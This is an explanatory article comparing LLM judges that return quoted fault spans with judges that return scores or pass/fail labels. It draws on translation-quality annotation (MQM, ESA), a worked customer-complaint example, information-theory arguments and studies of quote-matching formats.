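# LLM judges that quote faults, compared with scores and pass/fail labels

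## What can an automated judge report about a text?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to evaluate writing. Developers use LLM judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures mostly compare a text's wording with that of a reference answer, which misses much of what makes a text right or wrong.

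*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a judge as a function that takes the text to be evaluated, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one text alone, two texts compared, or a list to rank) and sometimes a reference answer. The judge can return a result, an explanation and feedback on how to improve the text, though many judges return only the result.

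The generator is the model or system that wrote the text, and the specification is the set of written requirements the text should meet. A reviser is a model that uses the judge's output to rewrite the text, and it is often the generator itself. A developer may also use the judge's output to improve the generator or to find out why it keeps failing.

### A reply about a broken kettle

Suppose that a shop uses a language model to answer complaints, and that its specification has four requirements:

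- R1: state the 30-day deadline for returns.
- R2: promise only what the policy grants, which is a refund in 5 to 10 working days.
- R3: do not blame the customer.
- R4: apologise.

A customer reports a broken kettle, and the generator writes:

> We are sorry your kettle arrived broken. You should have checked the parcel at the door. We will refund you in full within 24 hours. Please return the kettle.

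The reply apologises, so it meets R4. It breaks the other three requirements by blaming the customer, promising the money far too soon, and asking for the kettle back without giving the deadline. A judge that detects all of this can report it in quite different forms.

One form is a scalar rating, or score, which is a single number for the quality of a text or of one aspect of it. The reply might get a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt usually has to explain what the numbers mean. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) asked models to score translations from 0 to 100, where 0 meant "No meaning preserved" and 100 meant "Perfect meaning and grammar".

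A binary label is a pass/fail verdict. The reply as a whole gets the label "fail". The judge can also label each requirement separately, in which case R1, R2 and R3 fail while R4 passes. This works only if someone has already split the specification into requirements.

A judge may add a justification, which explains the score or label in free prose. For the kettle reply, it might read, "The apology is fine, but the tone turns accusing and the refund promise is wrong." A justification can mention particular words in the text, but the format doesn't require it to.

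Extraction-style feedback, or "quoted faults" for short, does carry that obligation. The judge returns a list of spans, each with the requirement it breaks and usually a reason and a severity. A span is a continuous stretch of the text, anything from one word to the whole. Severity is a grade for how serious the fault is, most often minor, major or critical. For the kettle reply the list could look like this:

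| Quoted words | Breaks | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should have checked the parcel at the door" | R3 | minor | Blames the customer for the damage |
| "within 24 hours" | R2 | major | The policy grants a refund in 5 to 10 working days |
| (nothing to quote) | R1 | major | The 30-day deadline is missing |

The fault in the last row is hard to quote because a missing sentence has no words to copy, so judges need a convention for reporting it. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) reproduces a prompt in which the entry for an omitted phrase has an empty span and an explanation of what the translator left out.

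In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) treat a text as a sequence of units and give each annotation a start position, an end position, a category and an optional reason. If the units are words, the false promise in the kettle reply starts at word 23, ends at word 25 and has the category R2. A judge can also quote the words themselves instead of giving their positions. The baseline prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a paper on finding translation errors, requires text copied exactly from the translation, along with a category and a severity, or an empty list if the translation has no errors.

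Real translations show the same contrast as the kettle example. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) discuss the English sentence "The newer items are bagged only", which a system translated into German as if the items came with luggage. A judge can give this translation a score of 85 out of 100, or it can quote "mit Gepäck versehen", the words about luggage, and mark them as a major mistranslation.

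### Where marking spans came from

People marked faults in machine-written texts, especially in machine translation, well before language models could. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, first used ratings for adequacy and fluency in 2006, switched to ranking translations against each other in 2008, and adopted a continuous score from 0 to 100 in 2017. None of these methods shows which part of a translation is wrong.

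In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each error in the text and gives it a type and a severity. MQM dates from 2014 and came out of QTLaunchPad, a project funded by the European Union. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchy of error types under seven broad dimensions. For instance, mistranslation and omission are types of accuracy error. Each project is meant to use only the types that fit its specification, not the full hierarchy. An error can also be critical in one project and minor in another, according to *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial.

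Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) brought MQM into translation research on a large scale with *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of ten "systems" per language pair, some of them human translators, and the resulting ranking differed sharply from the one WMT had published. In English to German, WMT's scores had placed one of the three human translations last of the ten, while MQM placed it third, behind the other two. Much of this correction seems to have come from who did the rating rather than from the marking of errors. A separate group of professionals gave the same translations plain scores from 0 to 6 and also ranked the three human translations highest.

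Outside translation, *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes a protocol for finding errors in basketball reports that neural systems wrote from game statistics. Annotators marked every untrue statement, sorted it into one of six categories (wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, misleading context, not checkable, other) and supplied a correction. In one sample text they marked "Monday" because the game took place on a Wednesday. They did not rate the severity of errors. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test read each report, and the researchers merged their annotations by majority vote. Together, the workers found 418 errors in 21 reports averaging 289 words, including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. Annotating each report cost about $30, plus half an hour of a researcher's time.

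Thomson and Reiter's pilot work also showed that annotators can mark the same mistake in different ways. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator can mark both numbers, which counts as two errors, or the name, which counts as one. They told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, which settles the count only by convention. The protocol still spread. *Generation Challenges* (2021) describes a shared task that used 90 reports annotated this way and invited other researchers to find such errors more cheaply.

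MQM remained expensive because it needs trained experts to classify every error. In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA), which drops the error types. Annotators mark spans as minor or major errors, use a special tag for missing content, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. In a trial on English to German translations, ESA was faster and cheaper than MQM and ranked the systems about as well. WMT has since adopted it for its main human evaluation. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked spans across 48 systems in the 2026 release, all with a severity but no error type.

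Researchers began giving the same task to language models in 2023. In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT-4 a prompt modelled on the guidelines for human annotators, with the same three worked examples for every language pair. In the same year, Fernandes and colleagues had Google's PaLM-2 models list errors with a severity and a category, then used a fixed formula to compute the score. Kasner and colleagues later used several models to mark errors in reports generated from data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. As the propaganda task shows, a span can carry any label, not only a fault.

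Studies disagree about how well the models do this. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, report error detection at the level of human experts for about a twentieth of the cost. But *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that humans agree better with each other than with the models on most error categories.

### How MQM turns marked spans into a score

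An MQM annotator does not choose a number. The number comes from arithmetic on the marked errors, and the severities do most of the work. Lommel and colleagues give four levels with default multipliers:

| Severity | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable or clear the text is | 1 |
| Major | Seriously harms understanding, reliability or use | 5 |
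| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

Each error costs its severity multiplier times a weight for its type, which is 1 unless the project decides otherwise. The sum of these costs is the penalty total, and the basic version of the score is

score = 100 × (1 − penalty total ÷ number of words).

*Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), from the same tutorial, gives an example. A translation has three minor errors of one type (3 points), two major errors of a type with weight 2 (2 × 5 × 2 = 20 points) and seven minor errors of a third type (7 points), for a total of 30 points. If the sample had 1,000 words, the score would be 97.

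A threshold then turns the score into a pass/fail label. Lommel and colleagues give an example threshold of 99, which allows ten penalty points per thousand words. A translation with 30 points therefore fails. They suggest that a client for legal translation might tolerate only five points per thousand words, while a client for informal technical help might tolerate 28. Many systems also fail a text automatically for a single critical error.

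Scores of this kind bunch up just below 100, where people find them hard to interpret, so calibration stretches the scale. If a client accepts up to 20 penalty points per thousand words and wants the pass mark to be 85, then 20 penalty points must lower the score by 15, and each one lowers it by 0.75. A text with 15.6 penalty points per thousand words scores 100 − (15.6 × 0.75) = 88.3 and passes.

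The kettle reply has two major faults and one minor one, so its penalty total is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. Over 29 words, that gives a score of 62. If the shop classed a false promise about money as critical, the total would rise to 31 and the score would fall below zero, though the quoted words would be the same. Even a single minor fault in 29 words lowers the score by more than three points, enough to fail at a threshold of 99. Lommel and colleagues cite a large buyer of translations who found the scoring too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones.

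Freitag and colleagues use a simpler scheme for research, without dividing by length. A major error adds 5 to the score and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to separate into individual errors scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 25. The kettle reply would get 11. The researchers left out the critical level because they expected annotators to disagree about it. To set the weight for a major error, they tried values from 1 to 10, resampled the data, and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the power to tell systems apart.

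Unless the score is corrected for length, a longer text gets more penalty points than a shorter one of the same quality. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a segment with two major errors, whose penalty doubles from 10 to 20 if the segment appears twice. The total also depends heavily on who marks the errors. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated an MQM evaluation of the same translations with new annotators, the average number of errors marked per segment fell from 3.37 to 0.53, and the average penalty fell from 7.1 to 1.2. The rankings changed much less, with the two groups agreeing on which system was better in 94.9% of the pairs.

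ESA allows a direct test of the formula, because its annotators both mark error spans and choose a score themselves. Kocmi and colleagues computed an MQM-style score from the ESA spans and compared both sets of scores with the original MQM evaluation. The annotators' own scores reproduced the MQM ranking of systems more closely than the computed scores did. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the formula did worse because the ESA annotators were translators and bilingual speakers without MQM training.

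## What do a score and a pass/fail label leave out?

One reason to quote faults is that different faults can produce the same score. With the usual MQM weights, one major error carries the same 5-point penalty as five minor ones, so a translation that gets a dosage wrong can score the same as one with five clumsy phrases. The kettle reply's penalty of 11 could also have come from one major and six minor faults, or from eleven minor ones.

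The score is computed from the spans and the label from the score, but a reader can't recover the score of 11 from "fail", or the span "within 24 hours" from 11. Still, the ESA annotators' own scores did better than the computed ones, which suggests that an overall impression can capture something the list of faults lacks.

### Counting the information

Information theory lets us measure the loss in bits. Identifying one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and identifying one of N takes log₂ N bits. A 40-word text has 40 spans of one word, 39 of two words, and so on down to one span of 40 words, for a total of 40 × 41 ÷ 2 = 820 spans.

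| Judge's output | Possible outputs | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One pass/fail label | 2 | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Separate labels for four requirements | 16 | 4 |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 |
| One span in a 40-word text | 820 | 9.68 |

These figures are maximums, and real judges convey less. If a judge passes nine texts out of ten, its label carries only 0.47 bits on average. Quoted spans also carry less than the maximum, because no sensible judge would quote "broken. You should" from the kettle reply. Some spans also identify the same fault, as "within 24 hours" and "refund you in full within 24 hours" both identify the same false promise. A reviser would probably make the same correction after reading either, so the bits that distinguish them are of little use.

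A bigger problem is that the count doesn't measure whether the judge is right. A program that picked one of the 820 spans at random would also produce 9.7 bits, but none of them would be about the faults in the text. The extra bits help only if they are correct and the reader can use them. Someone who only has to decide whether to send the reply may not need to know where the fault is.

### STRIDE's version of the argument

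Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, state the argument formally. They train one model to solve problems in steps and a second model, the verifier, to judge each step. Let R be the reward for a solution and Z the ideal guidance, meaning the correct logical steps. The information that R gives about Z cannot exceed the entropy of R, which is the average amount of information in R itself:

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R)

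If the reward is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side is at most 1 bit. Zhang and colleagues add that a vast number of different solutions share each reward, including solutions with quite different mistakes. They illustrate this with the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One wrong step is 2x = 13 + 5, and another jumps straight to x = 3. Both get a reward of 0.2, whereas the written comments differ: the first concerns a mishandled +5 and the second concerns missing intermediate steps. (The second comment doesn't mention that x should be 4. It contains far more information than "0.2" and still misses the wrong answer.)

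The inequality is correct, but it limits what a reward can convey without guaranteeing that a comment conveys more. Comments are subject to the same inequality, with a higher limit. The argument also assumes that ideal guidance exists, which is more reasonable for an equation than for an essay, where good editors may want different changes. The 1-bit limit applies to a single binary reward. A verifier that gives each step of a ten-step solution its own 0 or 1 can convey up to 10 bits, and the first 0 shows where the solution went wrong.

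STRIDE's experiments show more clearly when the extra information helps. When all attempts at a problem fail and the verifier detects the failure, the system finds the first step the verifier rejected. The solver then restarts from that step, where it can see the verifier's comment, and also from each earlier step. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, so a bad comment may waste an attempt but does not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

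The main comparison was with TANGO, a method that trains a similar verifier but converts its verdicts into numerical rewards for each step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 51.1% for STRIDE, 46.1% for TANGO, and 37.0% for training on final answers alone. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, STRIDE led TANGO by only 2.5 points, and the averages varied by about 2 points between runs.

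Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Where the solver restarts | Comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | No | 74.6% |
| First wrong step | No | 74.8% |
| First wrong step | Yes | 78.5% |
| First wrong step and all earlier steps | No | 79.1% |
| First wrong step and all earlier steps | Yes | 84.6% |

Comments added 3.7 points with one restart and 5.5 points with several. But training with several restarts and no comments scored 4.5 points higher than ordinary training, so the comments account for only part of STRIDE's advantage.

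The comments also had to be right. According to GPT-5, which checked a sample of the verifier's work, the verifier's accuracy at locating errors rose from 8% to 68% during training. When Zhang and colleagues used a verifier frozen before training, the solver reached 75.2%, barely better than with no restarts. The untrained verifier's comments could hold at least as many bits of information as the trained verifier's. These results come from numbered steps in problems with known answers, where faults are easier to locate than in ordinary prose.

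### What scores and labels are good for

Many decisions need only one or two bits of information. The shop can use a label to decide whether a reply goes straight to the customer or to an employee. Average scores over a thousand replies can show which of two generators is better, and a weekly pass rate can show whether a new prompt has made the replies worse. Computing an average takes almost no work, but someone has to count or group the faults in a thousand lists before they can be summarized this way.

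These uses require reasonably stable scores. In a test reported in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges scored 5,000 responses ten times each, with some randomness in the sampling. At least one rating in five differed from the same judge's most common score for that response. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Averaging over many texts reduces the random part of this error, but it won't correct a judge that is consistently too generous. Rankings can also depend on the method used, because judges often score one answer higher and then prefer the other in a direct comparison, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

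Thresholds are hardest to trust when bad texts are rare. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, had judges rate news summaries from 1 to 5 and treated ratings of 3 or below as unacceptable. They compared the results with ratings from three developers of summarisation systems, who found 7.1% of the summaries unacceptable for fluency and 9.6% for consistency with the source article. A judge that passed every summary would therefore have been right about fluency 92.9% of the time without finding any bad summaries.

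For this reason, Li and colleagues looked at precision, the share of flagged summaries that really are bad, and recall, the share of bad summaries that the judge flags. GPT-4's results were:

| Aspect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 52% | 43% |
| Relevance | 44% | 69% |

If 71 of a thousand summaries were unacceptable for fluency, GPT-4 would find about 31 of them at these rates and wrongly flag about 28 acceptable ones. Panels of three strong models did slightly better than single judges, and crowd workers did worse than GPT-4. The judges in this study are old, and current models may well do better, but the study shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge can find bad texts. Judges that quote faults have the same problem, because they can still overlook faults.

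### Are binary labels more reliable than rating scales?

One remedy for unstable scores is to give the judge fewer verdicts to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compares human and LLM verdicts on whether research reports meet detailed criteria. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three, where the third allowed partial credit. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each verdict, then averages the results so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Much of the gain of about 20 points for binary labels could come from the task being easier, because if all verdicts are equally common, random guessing scores 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

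Agreement rates on longer scales also call for caution, because more options leave more room to disagree. In a small test in *PersistBench* (2026), three judges gave identical ratings to 40% of 30 samples on a five-point scale, but to only 13% on a ten-point scale. When adjusted for the length of the scale, the spread of the ratings was only slightly smaller with five points than with ten.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that models match human ratings best on a scale from 0 to 5, but its results also suggest that the task matters a lot. On a reliability measure where 1 is perfect agreement, panels of models reached 0.97 when rating how similar two sentences were, but only 0.57 when rating summaries, compared with 0.93 for people rating summaries.

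There is also evidence against binary labels. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that check how AI agents use software tools, recommends keeping a middle verdict of 0.5. When it collapsed three verdicts into two, the new ranking of judges had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). However, it counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded the judges that hedged most often. The result is good evidence that a middle verdict can hold information, but it does not show how the judges would have answered if forced to choose.

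Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) come closer in *CheckEval* to separating the effect of the scale from that of the question. They replace a broad rating, such as fluency from 1 to 5, with a checklist of yes/no questions, and the score is the share of answers that are "yes". They tested 12 judges on news summaries and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.09 with ordinary ratings and 0.48 with the checklist.

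Converting the ordinary ratings into two values raised agreement only to 0.11. For the three largest open models, the conversion raised agreement from 0.05 to 0.32, but the checklist reached 0.67. So the narrow questions seem to matter more than the binary format. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, provides similar evidence. Replacing broad ratings with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82, even though each checklist item allowed a partial mark.

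Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Lee and colleagues compared the judges with people, the checklist helped less, raising the average correlation with human ratings of the summaries from 0.40 to 0.48.

### Labels for separate requirements

A checklist, which gives a separate label for each rule, falls between a single verdict and a list of quotes. For the kettle reply, it shows all three rules that the reply broke, including the one about the deadline, but the reader still has to find the false promise. That takes a moment in a four-sentence reply but could take an hour in a long contract.

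Labeling smaller pieces of a text shows more precisely where a fault is. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate medical answers, includes a format that collects a rating for each sentence and marks the whole answer incorrect if any sentence is incorrect. If the shop's judge checked every sentence against every requirement, it would produce 16 labels for the kettle reply and locate the false promise in the third sentence. With 100 sentences and 20 requirements, it would produce 2,000 labels, presumably nearly all passes.

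Checklists are another reason to distrust a simple count of bits. Lee and colleagues used 113 questions for each summary. The answers could in principle carry 113 bits, which is more than the total for ten spans quoted from a 40-word text. But some of the questions overlap, so the answers carry less information than that. For example, one question can be whether all words are spelled correctly and another whether proper nouns are, and a misspelled name fails both.

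Checklists don't always help, either. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of generating checklists with eight judges, using the checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 cases when the judges compared two answers, and in none when they scored single answers. Lee and colleagues themselves found that strict yes/no questions could give poor chatbot replies uniformly low scores, which hid how much the replies differed in quality. They also expect problems with long texts that are good in one half and poor in the other, since a single "yes" or "no" has to cover both.

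### What if the score comes with a good justification?

The comparison so far has been between quotes and bare verdicts, which favours quoting because a judge can also explain a score in its own words. For example, it could give the kettle reply a 2 and write, "It blames the customer for not checking the parcel and promises a refund within 24 hours, but the policy allows up to 10 working days." A reviser could find both faults from that explanation.

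There is some evidence that a judge's written reasons contain information that its score leaves out. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) trained simple statistical models to predict human ratings from a judge's score and written reasons. On four datasets, the models predicted human ratings better than the judge's own scores did. Some of the improvement may have come from training on human ratings, which could correct an overly generous judge even if the written reasons were useless.

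Justifications can also show that a score measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues read the judges' reasons and found that some low coherence ratings were based on capitalisation or factual errors. A developer who saw only the scores would have looked for badly organised summaries.

It is less clear whether writing a justification makes the score more reliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. But in Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, agreement between the 12 judges was 0.08 with a method that asked for a brief explanation before the rating, about the same as without the explanation.

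Compared with a good prose justification, a list of quoted faults mainly adds a fixed form. Each fault has its own entry, and a program can check whether the quoted words occur in the text. A prose justification can be just as specific, or as vague as "the tone turns accusing". STRIDE's comments are prose attached to numbered steps, so its results support explanations tied to a specific place in the text, rather than quotation in particular. An experiment to measure the effect of quoting itself would have to compare a quoted list with a justification that describes the same faults.

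## How is a judge made to quote the words at fault?

A judge quotes faults because its prompt asks for them in a fixed format. A program then looks for each quote in the text and sets aside any entry whose words it can't find. For the kettle reply, the prompt could read:

> The reply below must meet these requirements:
>
> R1: State the 30-day deadline for returns.
> R2: Promise only what the policy grants, which is a refund in 5 to 10 working days.
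> R3: Do not blame the customer.
> R4: Apologise.
>
> List every place where the reply breaks a requirement. For each one, give:
>
> - quote: the words at fault, copied exactly from the reply and no longer than necessary
> - rule: the number of the requirement
> - reason: one short sentence
> - severity: minor, major or critical
>
> If something required is missing, leave the quote empty. If the reply meets every requirement, return an empty list.

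The judge can answer in JSON, a common format for data that programs have to read:

```json
[
  {"quote": "You should have checked the parcel at the door",
   "rule": "R3",
   "reason": "Blames the customer for the damage",
   "severity": "minor"},
  {"quote": "within 24 hours",
   "rule": "R2",
   "reason": "The policy grants a refund in 5 to 10 working days",
   "severity": "major"},
  {"quote": "",
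   "rule": "R1",
   "reason": "The 30-day deadline is missing",
   "severity": "major"}
]
```

The requirements are numbered so that the program can reject an entry that cites a nonexistent requirement, and can count how often a thousand replies break each one. The prompt requires the judge to list every violation because it might otherwise stop after finding one serious fault, which is enough for a "fail". The prompt also allows an empty list so that the judge can follow the instructions without reporting a fault in a good reply.

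Asking a judge to mark every error can also lead to false alarms, so some prompts ask it to be more selective. In *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's o3 model to mark an error only when it was confident, and to mark only the smallest stretch of text containing the error. They then compared its marks with human annotators' marks, character by character. A smaller share of the model's marks were false alarms (precision rose from 22% to 27%), but it missed more of what the annotators had marked (recall fell from 38% to 32%).

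A good list of faults is useless if the program can't read it. When Yeom and colleagues ran Kocmi and Federmann's GEMBA-MQM prompt with a JSON format, the model often wrote explanations around the JSON, so the program couldn't parse the answers. Telling the model to leave out the explanations raised its average F1, which combines precision and recall, from 2.7 to 16.5 out of 100.

The software that runs a model can also restrict its output to valid JSON with the right fields and labels. But Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) found in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that this didn't always improve results. Without the restriction, models sometimes reasoned in writing before they answered, which could help. Models that reason separately before filling in the format don't lose this benefit.

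### Does each quote match the text?

The simplest check is to search the text for an exact match to the quote. This rejects a real quote over a trivial difference, such as "Within 24 hours" where the text has "within 24 hours". According to Semin and colleagues, models tend to correct typos, capital letters and even factual mistakes as they copy. In one of their tests, a model changed "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens", and the search found nothing. The same tendency could lead a judge to correct the mistake it is supposed to quote.

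*TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of whether models' answers respect professional codes of ethics, shows how much the strictness of the matching check matters. Its judge ruled 1,343 times that an answer had broken a prohibition, and each time it cited a fragment as coming from the answer. Of these fragments, 62.3% occurred in the answer word for word. In another 288 cases the judge had dropped only formatting symbols, and in 133 it had shortened or reordered the words. The remaining 85 fragments, or 6.3%, did not occur in the answer at all.

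*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser check. A quote passes if it matches exactly or differs only in capitals, spacing, dashes or quotation marks. A quote with an ellipsis also passes if the pieces on either side occur in the right order. The check ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, which makes it harder to assemble a quote from stray words.

In one study, 14 models answered 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and were asked to back each claim with a short quote. The quotes came from a source document rather than a text under evaluation, but the copying is much the same. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 94% of the quotes passed a check against the source that allowed inexact matches. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100%. The exceptions were three lightweight models: GPT-4.1 mini at 66%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69% and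 GLM-4.7 Flash at 79%. Requiring exact matches would have lowered Haiku's rate to 45%.

A program could also accept near matches, but it might then match "within 14 hours" to "within 24 hours", where the one character that differs changes the meaning. It seems safer to ignore only formatting differences and, for any other mismatch, ask the judge to copy the words again. If the second attempt also fails, the program can drop the entry or pass it to a person. Retrying is also risky, because a judge that was wrong about the text may pick other words to support the same criticism.

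### Other ways to mark a span

Copying the words is only one way to point at a fault. Here are four ways to mark the false promise in the kettle reply:

| Method | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Copying | `"within 24 hours" = R2` |
| Tagging | The whole reply again, including `in full <R2>within 24 hours</R2>.` |
| Positions | `[116:131] = R2` |
| Constrained copying | `"within 24 hours" = R2`, while software blocks any words that are not in the reply |

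The positions count characters from the start of the reply, beginning at 0, and the second number is the position just after the span. Models are bad at counting characters because they process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and have no direct record of how many characters each token contains. Even a small error ruins the span. For example, if both numbers are ten too low, the judge marks "u in full withi".

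Constrained copying limits which tokens a model can choose as it writes. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and LogitMatch, a method from Semin and colleagues, rules some of them out. The model writes freely outside quotes. When it begins a quote, LogitMatch blocks every token that does not occur in the text. From then on, the model can only continue with what comes next in the text or close the quotation marks. After "within", for example, it can write "24" or end the quote, but it can't write "two days". The model therefore can't invent a quote, but it can still quote the wrong words. LogitMatch also needs access to the token probabilities, which some models, such as GPT-5 mini, do not provide.

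Tagging usually requires the most output, since the judge has to write out the whole text. Marking the two quotable faults in the kettle reply takes about 214 characters with tags, 132 with copied words and 34 with positions, according to Semin and colleagues' formulas, which leave out reasons and severities. If the same two faults were in a contract of 10,000 characters, tagging would take slightly more than 10,000 characters and copying would still take 132.

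Semin and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks:

- finding the names of people, places and organisations in 7,523 texts in 13 languages
- finding grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English
- finding errors in 867 translations from English into nine languages
- finding word patterns in 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words, for example every word followed by "dry" unless "house" comes first.

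They invented the last task to test spans that occur more than once. They used four open models and GPT-5 mini, ran each one five times, and measured F1 by counting characters that had the right label. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model:

| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Positions | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
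| Positions, with numbers inserted into the text | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Copied words | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Copied words and occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| Constrained copying | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| Constrained copying and occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

Plain positions did worst throughout. Inserting a position number before each word helped GPT-5 mini far more than Qwen. GPT-5 mini's F1 for names rose from 38.3 to 78.9, about the same as with copying. Qwen's F1 for names with plain positions rose from 19.1 to 69.8 when it could reason first, but it sometimes counted the characters one by one and reached its length limit before giving an answer.

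Tags clearly performed best on grammar. The grammar errors average only four characters, and a typical text contains 14 of them, so the quoted words alone often don't show where the error is. Tags may also have had an unfair advantage, because the models' training data probably included a lot of similarly tagged text. Constrained copying did better than ordinary copying on grammar but not on names, where Qwen's result fell slightly.

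Of the four tasks, finding translation errors is the closest to a judge's usual work, and the choice of method made little difference there. Even Gemma 4 31B, which scored highest on most of the tasks, reached only 14.2 with tags. Deciding what counts as an error, which human annotators also disagree about, seems to be much harder than pointing to it.

The best method also depends on the model. Yeom and colleagues tried three formats on translation errors with an otherwise identical prompt, and got these F1 results:

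| Model | Copied words | Positions | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| o4-mini | 17.4 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| o3 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 27.1 |

GPT-4.1 answers directly, while o3 and o4-mini reason first. Only the reasoning models gained from tags, and they also did better with positions than with copied words. This is consistent with Qwen improving when it could reason. Yeom and colleagues suspect that tags help because the model has to mark an error before it grades it, as human ESA annotators do, but they did not test this explanation separately.

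### When the quoted words occur twice

The word "kettle" occurs twice in the reply. If a judge quotes only that word, the program can't tell which occurrence to mark. One remedy is to ask for an occurrence number, so the judge writes "kettle, 2" for the last word of the reply. On the pattern task, this raised Qwen's F1 from 42.8 to 70.1, and Gemma 4 31B reached 94.7. It made little difference on names and translation errors, because few of those spans were ambiguous. It also requires the judge to count again, though counting occurrences of a word is easier than counting characters.

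Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, use the surrounding words instead of counting to identify a repeated error span. They trained GemSpanEval, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, to list translation errors in JSON. When an error span is not unique, the model also gives its context, adding a word on each side until the longer passage occurs only once. For the second "kettle", the context would be "the kettle", since the first one follows "your".

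About 22% of the error spans that GemSpanEval marked in its competition entry were not unique, but they were short and made up only 5% of the marked characters. Adding the context therefore improved F1 by just 0.08 points on English to German. That gain probably understates the practical value, because F1 here counts characters. If one "not" is wrong in a contract with dozens of them, a reviser who deletes a different one spoils a correct clause and leaves the error in place.

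In tests on 2024 data, GemSpanEval had an average F1 of 20.3, about the same as the 20.5 of XCOMET-XXL, a model that labels every token of a translation instead of quoting errors. But generating quotes can fail in ways that labelling tokens can't. For example, GemSpanEval sometimes repeated itself until its JSON was invalid, and Juraska and colleagues had to use an earlier version's output for those translations.

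Tagged Span Annotation, the format that Yeom and colleagues designed, gives each fault its own numbered pair of tags. The details follow in a separate list:

```
We are sorry your kettle arrived broken. <v0>You should have
checked the parcel at the door</v0>. We will refund you in full
<v1>within 24 hours</v1>. Please return the kettle<v2></v2>.
```

0: minor, R3
1: major, R2
2: major, R1
```

A tag marks one place in the reply, so it shows which occurrence of a repeated word is meant, and an empty pair of tags can show where something is missing. However, the judge has to reproduce the rest of the reply correctly, because a changed word shifts the position of everything after it. The program that Semin and colleagues wrote for tagged text treats each position as an estimate. If the tagged words aren't there, it searches for their nearest occurrence.

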